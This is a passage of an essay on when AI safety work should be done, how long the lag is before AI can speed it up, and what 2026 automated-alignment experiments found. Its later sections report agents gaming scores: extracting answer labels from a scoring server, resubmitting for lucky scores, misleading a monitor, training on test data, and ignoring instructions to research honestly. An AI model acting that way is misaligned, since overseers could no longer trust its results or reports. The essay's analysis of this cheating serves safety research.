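Hanson allows one exception to the fifth premise. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, he grants that early work could make sense if a small team's AI might soon and suddenly become more powerful than the rest of the world combined. He thinks many people overestimate the chance of this. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he is puzzled that so many experts reject the sudden scenario and still consider the work urgent.

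The first two premises are mostly true. For example, researchers had to speculate about deception before they had a model like o1. The third is already true of problems that a computer can score. But Hanson's conclusion depended on AI being at least a century away. He compared building an AI safety field in 2019 to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war. His rule was that if a field takes a certain number of years to build, people should start about that many years before they need it.

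Applying that rule now leads to the opposite conclusion. Ord recalls that ten years ago he didn't know what the political scientist Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners. If a field takes about ten years to build and the median date for transformative AI is 12 years away, building needs to start now. Someone who expects transformative AI in the 2040s could wait only a little longer.

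Some commenters on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a LessWrong reply to Hanson, disputed the fourth premise. Another had argued for waiting because "solving problems is mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted". They answered that putting a thousand times the resources into a science hasn't made it a thousand times faster, and that fifty mediocre physicists couldn't have replaced Einstein. A researcher who stops working on alignment today also doesn't cause extra researchers to appear later. Funders can save, but money will probably be plentiful once the danger is obvious, and good researchers will still be hard to find.

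But another commenter pointed out that some problems need only a single breakthrough, as public-key encryption did. On such problems, ten independent teams are far more likely to succeed than one. AI labour also makes the fourth premise more plausible than it was in 2019, because money may soon buy the work of thousands of capable researchers. But it will buy only the kinds of research AI can do, at whatever price the developers charge at the time.

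Ord had hoped that someone would model these trade-offs quantitatively, and Cook and Corlouer did so for funders in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). They tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were spending at most 3% at the time. This is evidence against hoarding, but in most cases the best schedule was only 5% to 15% better than spending just the interest.

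### Endgame safety

Byrnes raises a different objection in *"Endgame safety" for AGI*. He uses the term for safety work that people put off until they are building, or already have, powerful AI that could get irreversibly out of control. Some work has to wait until then. For example, nobody can check the effect of a bug in AGI source code, or of a cosmic ray flipping a bit, until the code exists. Byrnes accepts that endgame researchers will know more than today's researchers, but he thinks they will be much worse off in other ways and that people who argue for waiting overlook this.

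AGI developers will, above all, be short of time, because if they don't deploy AGI soon, someone less careful probably will. Many things take a certain amount of calendar time, and a hundred times as many people won't do them a hundred times faster. Byrnes expects this to be especially true of research that clarifies confused concepts. Getting a new idea widely accepted can take years more, and for evolution and plate tectonics it seems to have happened only after some stubborn opponents died. Engineers also need time to design, build and debug supporting software. A field that hires too quickly ends up with less competent people who need a lot of training.

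Byrnes was writing about human researchers, and AI help weakens some of these points. Additional copies of a model don't have to be recruited or trained, and agents can write a lot of the software. But people still have to judge what the copies produce, so experienced researchers remain in short supply. AI help seems to weaken the point about consensus very little. A patient AI tutor might have persuaded some of the geologists who rejected plate tectonics, but those geologists had already heard good arguments from other geologists.

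Byrnes also replies that researchers can recognise a failure without knowing how to fix it. If an early AGI reliably deceives people in tests, researchers may have no idea how to stop it. An apparent fix may only make the system better at not getting caught. Or researchers may need to throw out the whole approach and start again, with no time left to do so.

In Anthropic's August experiment, Sonnet found ways to improve an early version of Opus within 60 hours. This suggests that AI can now fix some known failures quickly, which is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Byrnes. But Sonnet was trying to raise alignment scores, and a patch that only hid the problem might raise them too.

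Byrnes adds that early findings can still influence which kind of AI people build. By the endgame, one approach will probably be so far ahead that no safer alternative can catch up. Delaying deployment will also be harder once many powerful groups think they can win the race.

These replies are compatible with the premises about better knowledge and better tools, but they refute the conclusion that people should save nearly everything for later. It makes sense to put off work that needs the actual system or that AI will soon do with little effort, but not work that takes many steps in a fixed order or has to change many people's minds. Byrnes himself thinks it is obvious that people should do some safety work now, leave some for the endgame and plan for both.

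### The argument for hastening

Some people argue that if the best safety work can't begin until capable AI exists, people should build capable AI sooner. Byrnes considers this plainly mistaken, because capable AI will come anyway and researchers can do that work then. Building it some years sooner would lose those years of earlier research, as if all the alignment researchers had hibernated through them.

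He acts on this view himself. When safety researchers ask how he thinks future AGI will work, he declines to answer because a correct answer might help someone build it. He would rather they work on something else until somebody publishes the missing piece, which he thinks is bound to happen eventually.

A commenter complained that Byrnes had misdescribed the people he was arguing against. Byrnes had linked to a post by Kaj Sotala as an example of the bad argument, but Sotala is quoted in the discussion under the post as saying that capabilities research now would allow a longer period for effective alignment research. The comparison with hibernation doesn't rebut that claim, which is about how long the endgame lasts. The commenter also doubted that anyone seriously held the cruder view. Byrnes moved the better version of the argument from a footnote into the main text and said he regretted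 the post's snarky tone, but he insisted that some people hold the cruder view and pointed to one of the comments he had received.

The better version of the argument usually relies on spare computing power, or "hardware overhang". Bostrom warns that chips could keep improving during a pause in AI research, and capabilities would then jump when research resumed. If developers had been using a large share of the world's computing power for their smartest systems all along, progress would have come in smaller steps, giving people longer to respond.

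Byrnes thinks this relies on guessing which bottlenecks people will hit in which order, in both safety and capabilities. Sotala, for example, worried that more knowledge of neuroscience would shorten the endgame, but Byrnes says one could just as well want that knowledge now, to make the endgame start sooner. Byrnes also believes there is already far more computing power than AGI will need once people know how to build it, in which case it is too late to prevent an overhang.

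Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give another reason in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think intelligence probably has thresholds. The path from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was continuous but quick by evolutionary standards, so using up the spare chips wouldn't guarantee slow progress.

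A commenter on Soares's *A note about differential technological development* was more sympathetic to hastening AI development. This commenter cares most about the time between people understanding the basic shape of AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence, and thinks each doubling of that time could be worth around 0.5% to 1% of the future. Keeping real systems close to the limit of what is possible might lengthen it. This may once have been a good reason to speed up, but by 2026 the leading developers are already pushing very hard, so there is probably little gap left to close. The argument is now more relevant to the dangers of a pause than to the benefits of going faster.

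Another argument for hurrying doesn't depend on chips. A commenter on Byrnes's post supposed that AI will do much of the alignment research, so the outcome may depend on how much AI labour goes to safety. At the time, perhaps three developers had the most powerful models: OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. If only Anthropic used its AI labour for safety, the share would be about a third. After two more years, two other big technology companies and three start-ups that cared little about safety might have caught up, reducing the share to about an eighth. An earlier endgame might therefore be safer.

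The commenter listed several assumptions behind this, including that early AI can do useful alignment research, that it is trustworthy enough to be allowed to, and that the gain outweighs the human research time lost. The fractions are a bigger weakness, because they are based on the number of companies instead of computing power, and on the assumption that Anthropic would spend all its AI labour on safety. Cotra expects nearly all AI labour to go into capabilities by default.

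Suppose instead that all the developers are the same size, and that the careful one puts 5% of its AI labour into safety while the others put in none. Safety then gets about 1.7% of the developers' combined AI labour if there are three of them, and 0.6% if there are eight. If the careful developer raised its contribution to 20%, safety would get 2.5% even with eight developers. Persuading one company to do that would achieve more than hurrying by two years, and nobody would lose those two years of research.

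Bostrom has a better answer to Byrnes's question of what the rush is, which is that about 170,000 people die every day. In Bostrom's model, if people can choose both how fast to reach AGI and how long to pause afterwards, it is often best to reach AGI faster so that the burst of safety progress comes sooner. In one case, AGI would take five years by default, but the best plan is to launch superintelligence after 1.3 years.

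Bostrom counts only people alive today, and someone whose main goal is to avoid a catastrophe has much less reason to hurry. Hurrying also leaves fewer years to prepare.

### What AI will be worst placed to do

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people should now specialise in whatever AI systems will be "most comparatively disadvantaged" in during the period of near-human-level AI. Those systems will understand the situation much better than people do today, and they will think and move faster. They might be better than people at every task, but Cotra's advice depends only on their advantage being smaller on some tasks than on others. Cotra expects it to be small on work with a long lead time, which needs a lot of calendar time however many people or machines are assigned to it.

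Cotra's stockpile of masks and vaccines is the easiest case for starting early. Wiblin imagined an AI that designs an excellent defence against a new biological weapon and tells people to make ten billion of them, but turns out to be bad at manufacturing. Cotra found this plausible because feedback on such work comes slowly. A person can approve a plan in an afternoon, but it takes a year to find out whether the AI can manage the thousands of people and robots who carry it out. Nearsightedness also matters little here, since a good mask works against many germs that nobody has seen yet.

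AI could be very helpful in working out which terms of a treaty between the United States and China would benefit both sides and how to enforce them, so people can leave much of that work until later. But officials from both countries will probably still need to meet, talk and ratify the result. Cotra also thinks it takes years for an idea like this to become familiar enough that people think of asking AI to work out the details. The work of making it familiar therefore needs to start now, even though nobody yet knows what the treaty should say.

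**Deep theoretical research** is harder to place. Cotra expects some solutions to need several insights, each hard to reach without the one before. A hundred AIs working on such a problem would still have to find these insights one after another, which is a reason to start early. But AIs that think faster may also get through each step faster, and the rule is about what AI will do relatively badly, which need not be what takes people longest. The best candidates for early human work are probably the steps where someone has to choose a fruitful question or notice that a concept is muddled, because current models are poor at choosing ideas. People can leave steps that are mostly long calculations to AIs.

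## What the delay between capabilities and safety research consists of

The safety lag, which preparation aims to shorten, is the time between a new AI capability becoming available and safety research making full use of it or addressing the risks it brings. Suppose a developer finishes training a model that can run alignment experiments by itself. Before those experiments make anything safer, people have to notice what the model can do, get access to it and to enough computing power, give it tools, prepare tests to score its work, assign staff to direct it, check what it finds and get developers to adopt the results.

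### From noticing to adoption

It is hard to notice when AI becomes useful for safety research, because AI abilities are so uneven. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that funders should keep testing how well AI does their own work and the work they fund. Cotra worries that AI might become extremely good at technical safety research while staying bad at grantmaking. The funder's staff would then see little change in their own jobs and could miss the moment to spend heavily on AI labour.

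Cotra thinks people outside the leading companies may not be able to use the best model. The company that has it may refuse to sell access, or may charge too much, because the same chips could be training something more powerful. Cotra expects a fairly open market at the start of crunch time, with the leading companies within a month of each other, but is very unsure what happens after that.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, roughly estimated in another 80,000 Hours interview, in February 2025, that a quarter of OpenAI's computing power served outside customers, half went to experiments and a quarter went to big training runs. Once AI could automate AI research, he imagined a fifth going to the AI workers, three-fifths to experiments and a fifth to training, leaving almost nothing for customers. This is speculation about one company, but it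 means an outside safety group could lose its access just as the models become most useful. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites an argument that even outside evaluators with access miss more problems when developers restrict what they can examine.

Preparing tools and tests can take longer than the research itself. Before Wen and colleagues could run their agents, they had to build datasets, remove patterns that the agents might exploit, set up a server to score submissions and tune four earlier methods for comparison. Two of the researchers spent seven days on the tuning alone. The agents then took five days to do far better than those methods.

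Somebody also has to direct the agents. Organisations can be slow to reassign people, and last-minute hiring brings the problems that Byrnes describes.

Checking and adoption come next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on a production model, scores rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspected they hadn't properly extracted the necessary information from the model. A developer also cares whether a method runs efficiently on its hardware and fits its existing systems, and nobody had scored the agents on either.

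### The longest chain

Some of these stages can overlap, so the lag is shorter than their sum. In an example with invented numbers, noticing takes one month. Three things can then happen at the same time: building the tests takes four months, getting access and then fitting tools takes three, and assigning people takes two. Adopting a result then takes one month. These stages add up to eleven months of activity, but the lag is only six, because the longest chain of dependent steps is noticing, building the tests and adoption. The example leaves out checking, which is part of the research itself and is included in the arithmetic below.

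Cutting the time for access and tools from three months to one saves nothing, because the team still has to wait for the tests. Preparing the tests beforehand saves one month rather than four, because the team still has to wait three months for access and tools. If access and tools are also ready, the lag falls to four months, and if the staff are ready too, it falls to two.

So a preparation is hard to judge by itself. In this example, recruiting people saves no time if it is the first preparation the team makes, but two months if it is the last. The same applies to the steps within a stage, where serial depth sets a minimum time however many people help.

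*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes an experiment that sped up the wrong part of research. It gave AI research agents much better processors and left the rest of the budget the same. The agents' papers got no better, and their average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. Faster chips didn't help because the agents were bad at designing experiments.

### What a shorter lag is worth

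A simple formula shows how the lag compares with other things people might improve. Let $W$ be the length of the window and $L$ the lag, both in months. Let $p$ be the share of the work that AI can do, measured by the time people would have spent on it, and $s$ how many times faster AI does that share. Useful output, in months of ordinary human research, is then

$$(W-L)\times\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

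The fraction is the speed-up. If AI is ten times as fast as people, the speed-up is 3.6 when AI can do 80% of the work and 5.3 when it can do 90%. For a 12-month window, again purely as an illustration, this gives:

| | AI does 80% of the work | AI does 90% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 6-month lag | 21 months of research | 32 months |
| 2-month lag | 36 months | 53 months |

Cutting the lag from six months to two adds about 14 months of research, and raising AI's share from 80% to 90% adds about 10. Doing both adds 31 months, more than the two gains combined, because faster research adds more when there is more time to do it.

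The advantage of cutting the lag depends on how manual research is counted and how long the window is, though. The formula leaves out the research people do by hand while they are getting ready. Counting that research at their normal pace makes cutting the lag and raising AI's share almost equal, at about 38 months of research each. Without it, the two are equal for a window of about 14 months, and raising AI's share is clearly better for a three-year window. Preparing for a quick start therefore makes most sense for people who share Cotra's default expectation of a window of about a year.

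Raising $p$ from 0.8 to 0.9 is also harder than it sounds, because it means halving the work left to people. And $p$ is difficult to measure. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers review that code. Developers also do much besides writing code, so the 75% is not a measure of $p$. Google also reported finishing one complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. A sixfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least 83% of the work people did before.

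### Why human checking becomes the limit

The speed-up formula is known as Amdahl's law. It originally described how much faster a computer gets with extra processors, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies it to people working with AI agents. If AI does a share $p$ of the work, the speed-up can't exceed $1/(1-p)$ however fast the AI gets, because people still do the rest at the old speed. When AI does 80% of the work, the limit is 5. At that share, an AI ten times as fast as people gives a speed-up of 3.6, and one a hundred times as fast gives only 4.8.

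In this example, people start with a fifth of the work, but once the AI is ten times as fast, their part takes up 71% of the time. They can avoid some of the waiting by checking one project while the agents work on the next. Output might then reach the ceiling of 5, but people would be fully occupied, so faster AI would add nothing.

Checking can also cancel the gain from handing over more work. Suppose AI takes over another tenth of a project, but people spend as long checking that tenth as they used to spend doing it. The speed-up then falls from 3.6 to 3.4, because the AI's working time is added to theirs.

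The length of the delay depends a lot on how much easier it is to check research than to do it. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), which is about social science, argues that checking research takes the same expertise as producing it. For example, a researcher who has never sorted interview transcripts by hand can't tell whether an AI has picked out the right themes. Both can be true, because an expert may need only an afternoon to check an idea that would have taken her a month to find, while someone without her training may not be able to check it at all. In that case, the amount of time experienced researchers have limits how fast the research can go.

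Liang expects the human work to grow in proportion to the size of the project, because people have to specify what they want, divide the work into pieces an agent can handle, and check and correct the results. Even if each step has a 99% chance of being right, a hundred steps will all be right only 37% of the time, so someone has to check long projects along the way. Better agents reduce the human effort per step, but in Liang's model the total stays proportional to the size of the task until agents can handle the whole task alone. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality is an assumption, so the model is an explanation of the pattern, not proof that it must continue.

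One of those assumptions is that people do the checking, but sometimes a computer can do it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step of a proof, have made mathematics much easier to validate. But people still need to make sure the computer is checking the right thing. In *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026), agents designed methods for networked computers to agree with one another. People had to set the goals and safety requirements, build the test environments, interpret the apparent improvements and review the formal verification.

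AI could also review AI-written research, though the results so far are mixed. The AI reviewers in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* gave agents' papers too much credit compared with human reviewers. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents' reviews of their own drafts identified many of the same limitations as human experts did. However, one outside AI reviewer was much more lenient than the rest, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight in their final reports. AI reviewers might be good enough to reject weak work before a person sees it, but this is thin evidence for letting them approve anything important.

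Software companies may already be limited by how much code they can review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, which is a reason for some caution about the numbers. But *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) finds support for the same view in a Harvard study of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms.

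Scientists describe a similar problem. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) summarises a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 researchers. The researchers reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, but nearly half had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Alignment researchers who can't score their results automatically will probably have the same problem.

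### Greenblatt's estimate of the losses

Greenblatt has roughly estimated how much of AI's help would be lost in practice, in an essay on whether AI companies could convincingly show that their systems carry almost no existential risk. He supposes that AI better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual work arrives within four years, and asks how much extra research time earlier AI could provide before then. He assumes one year with AI that triples the rate of research labour, one year with AI that multiplies it by ten, and that people lose half the benefit. He concludes that they would gain about six extra years of research, five of them from the tenfold AI.

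His calculation, which he doesn't show, is easy to reconstruct. Two years at those rates yield 13 years of labour. People would have had two of those years anyway, so the benefit is 11 years, and half of that is 5.5 years.

The figure of one half is an assumption, and Greenblatt calls the whole scenario quite optimistic. It includes losses from delays in integrating AI into the work, from safety precautions, and from the particular difficulty of speeding up safety research. Preparation can shorten the delays, but that doesn't mean it could recover all 5.5 lost years. If delay were the only loss, it would take up six months of each year, the same as in the unprepared case in the table above.

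Greenblatt's other assumptions are generous too. He expects the tenfold AI to arrive less than a year before AI that outperforms the experts, so people may not have a full year to use it. Nearly all of the benefit also depends on their having good reason to believe that it isn't sabotaging the safety work. Ten times the labour would produce less than ten times the progress, because experiments need computing power. In forum comments, Greenblatt guesses that an AI company would value doubling its computing power about as much as making its workers 1.6 times as fast.

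### Four conditions for a useful preparation

To shorten the lag in a way that makes people safer, a preparation has to meet four conditions:

1. **It removes a limiting stage.** Time that people save anywhere else just becomes time spent waiting. The limit also moves as they prepare, so they should ask what will take longest once their other preparations are finished.
2. **The AI of the time could not do it quickly.** If agents could write a piece of software in a week once the window opens, writing it now shortens the lag by a week at most. It may still be worth writing for its use in the meantime.
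3. **It survives changes in how developers build models.** A set of tests that would save four months, but has only an even chance of still working, saves two months on average. Wen and colleagues found that their agents' ideas tended to exploit features of particular datasets and models, and tests designed around the models of 2026 could have the same weakness.
4. **It helps safety more than capabilities.** Output depends on the length of the window minus the lag. A tool that cuts the lag by a month gains nothing if it also speeds up AI development so much that the window closes a month earlier.

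The last two conditions often conflict. General software for running experiments will probably work with whatever model comes next, but capabilities researchers can use it just as well. A test for one kind of deception is much less useful to them, but it is also more likely to be out of date by the time AI nears human level. It is also hard to measure whether a tool helps safety or capabilities research more. *Autonomous Research Agents* similarly notes that no public benchmark yet measures whether systems that do research on their own help defenders more than attackers.

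## Tests and datasets for automated safety research

Some alignment problems are outcome-gradable, which means that a computer can score a proposed solution without anyone reading it. AI agents can start on such a problem as soon as they are capable enough, because they can try hundreds of ideas and check the score after each one. Building a test in advance therefore saves more time than it takes, since the agents don't have to wait for experienced researchers to judge each result.

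Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why few alignment problems come in this form. Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want to improve. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful system would do serious harm if it could, but they can't safely test this by giving it the chance. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results mean. Two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 show how much agents can do with good proxies and how much people have to build first.

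### Weak-to-strong supervision

In April, Wen and colleagues gave their agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model, the teacher, labels a set of examples and gets some of them wrong. A stronger model, the student, learns from those labels. The aim is to find a way of training the student that makes it much better than its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems smarter than themselves.

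The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{best possible accuracy}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

The best possible accuracy is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could be right 80%. If the student gets to 64.6% by learning from the teacher, it has recovered 4.6 of the 20 missing points, for a PGR of 0.23. If it gets to 79.4%, the PGR is 0.97.

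The team built three datasets beforehand, each made up of questions with two possible answers: which of two chat replies people prefer, whether a solution to a maths problem is right, or whether a piece of code works. Each dataset needed separate training examples for the teacher and the student, plus one test with similar examples and another with less familiar ones, such as harder problems in the coding dataset. The team balanced right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't do well just by guessing that hard problems have wrong answers.

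The teacher model had to be better than chance but clearly worse than the student, and both had to be small enough to train in under two hours, so the team picked open models with half a billion and four billion parameters. The scoring server held the correct test labels. Agents could send it their predictions as often as they liked and get a PGR back.

### Nine agents and two researchers

Two researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and set a human baseline of 0.23 on the chat dataset. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, using 800 agent-hours in total. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

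The researchers and agents worked under unequal conditions. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of what the agents had, and they were tuning other people's methods instead of inventing their own. But people will be short of calendar time during the window, and the agents got better results in less of it.

A bigger problem with the 0.97 is that the agents could check their score as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test more like practice material, so some of the gain may be specific to that test. Results on datasets the agents hadn't practised on are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on coding.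 It relied heavily on the student's own guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

The major catch, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, is that the team's trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, found no significant improvement. The accounts disagree about which method the team tried. Anthropic's summary calls it the most effective one, but the technical report describes a method that estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects the labels accordingly. That method had a PGR of only 0.78. If the technical report is right, nobody has reported a production trial of the method that scored 0.97. One failed trial of a different method is weak evidence against the 0.97 method, but the April experiment still produced no example of an agent's discovery helping a production model.

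### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the maths dataset, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. On the coding dataset, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They also identified which solutions came from the same AI model, and which models tended to be right. Agents also trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built the next round on it.

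The agents also used a trick to get correct labels from the scoring server. They changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score went up. Because each question had only two possible answers, one trial was enough to reveal the right one. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, despite working hard to make the datasets difficult to cheat on. When they fixed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Testing on less familiar examples didn't help much either, because shortcuts that worked on the familiar examples often worked on those too. The team disqualified the entries it caught, and it recommends testing every discovery on completely new datasets.

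Agents can also invalidate a test without any apparent trickery. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), which measures how well agents train language models, the evaluation questions for one benchmark were available online in a folder labelled "train". OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used them for training, although it had shown that it knew the rule against using test data.

### Ten alignment failures

The August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), had a more practical aim. It asked agents to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of models, one at a time. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, saw the score and tried again. The models they trained had two to seven billion parameters.

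This design closed some of the loopholes from April. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, so they couldn't extract the labels one by one. They knew which benchmarks counted towards the score but never saw the questions. A monitor, also a Claude model, read each method's code before it ran and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

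Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the new training had closed. They then took the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n shares. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of only 40%. If it makes no progress on the third, its geometric mean is zero, so an agent has to improve on every benchmark to score above zero.

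The best methods had these scores, according to Chen and colleagues:

| Failure | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Pursues a proxy instead of what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it knows are false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
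| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

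A low overall figure can include large improvements on individual benchmarks. On sycophancy, the winning method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, and the overall figure implies that it closed only about 8% on the third.

The researchers also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. It had to test the same mechanism as the others, because a fix for lying under pressure may not stop a model from lying when told to, but it had to use different material. For prompt injection, for example, the hidden benchmark tested the model as an agent with tools. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though the largest of these had only 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model is likely to have.

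As a final check, the researchers used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI invents scenarios to tempt the model into misbehaving and another grades the conversation. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure and conversation length. Nobody had used Petri to choose the winning methods, so this is probably the best evidence that the agents changed the models' behaviour and didn't only learn to beat the benchmarks.

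However, much of the agents' later progress may have been worthless. On deception, the untrained model had a Petri score of 7.5 (lower is better). A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced this to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it to 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method achieved nearly all of the winner's improvement. The researchers checked only four methods on each of these two failures, so they can't tell whether progress stopped or became too slow to detect.

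The training also had side effects. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but the tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), drops the word "reliably" from its title, and its abstract more fairly describes the methods as only "largely" preserving general capability.

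### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. On all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea but couldn't test it, see a score or revise it. The agents' winner was the best of around 150 methods they had tried and scored, so it also benefited from luck. The scoring was particularly hard on untested ideas, because failing to improve on a single benchmark or damaging a general ability reduced the score to zero. On three of the seven failures, every human idea scored zero. Some of those ideas might have needed only a small correction that one trial run would have revealed.

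In its summary of the study, Anthropic highlights deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 85% is an average of the best results from several runs and the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues see the study as evidence for dividing up the work, not as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, which supports this division.

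### How much cheating the monitors caught

After the runs, Chen and colleagues had AI monitors search 1,601 transcripts for cheating and confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved misleading the monitor that approved the code; some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was a winning method.

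The monitors could catch these cases partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing. One agent called resubmission "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Anthropic thinks the monitors probably caught most of the cheating but warns that this might not be true of future models.

There is some reason to doubt it even for current ones. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, gave AI monitors 169 research transcripts that all contained cheating, most of it inserted by the team, and asked them to identify the exact commands involved. A typical transcript had 264 commands, of which one was a cheat. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many cheats it found with how many of its accusations were correct. Chen and colleagues' figure of 39 is therefore best read as a minimum, though they didn't necessarily miss a third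 of their cases, because noticing that a transcript contains cheating somewhere is easier than finding the exact command.

### Sonnet 5 and the early version of Opus 4.8

In the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the agent's best method closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet's method needed only about 2,400 training examples, which the agent built from simple templates and public datasets.

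This is the most relevant result for anyone who hopes that each generation of AI will help align the next, but it has several limitations. Sonnet was only slightly weaker than Opus, scoring 156 against 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The early version had already had some alignment training. Sonnet was also working directly towards a good Petri score, so Petri was no longer the independent check it had been in the main experiment. Anthropic's full training has to deal with many problems besides these ten. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before relying on them.

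### Arcadia Impact's three runs

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, had a messier experience with three automated research runs, which it described in August 2026. In a typical run, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and made a couple of hundred submissions, which were scored on a hidden test and ranked on a leaderboard. The team also copied the agents' conversations partway through and asked the copies what the agents were working on. An agent could lie in reply, but the team found the answers surprisingly informative.

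One task was to teach a model made-up groups of items, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the rest of a group when given only some of it. Scores rose steadily and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well, but the check-ins showed that one agent had stopped its own work to copy a competitor. Another had decided that the public test was uninformative and was tuning its work to the hidden one. A third had concluded that the hidden score was mostly noise, and made more than ten almost identical submissions to see whether one would score well by chance.

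In another run, the agents had to write a blog post arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that researchers were picking up their opinions from it. An AI judge scored the posts. The team wanted the agents to gather evidence, but after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. The agents had noticed that the judge's scores were noisy, so they kept resubmitting the same text. They continued even after the team told them to do good research instead, apparently because their original instructions were to maximise the score. One agent did return to collecting evidence after a restart, but went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place. The team admits that asking for only one side of an argument may have suggested to the agents that honesty wasn't important.

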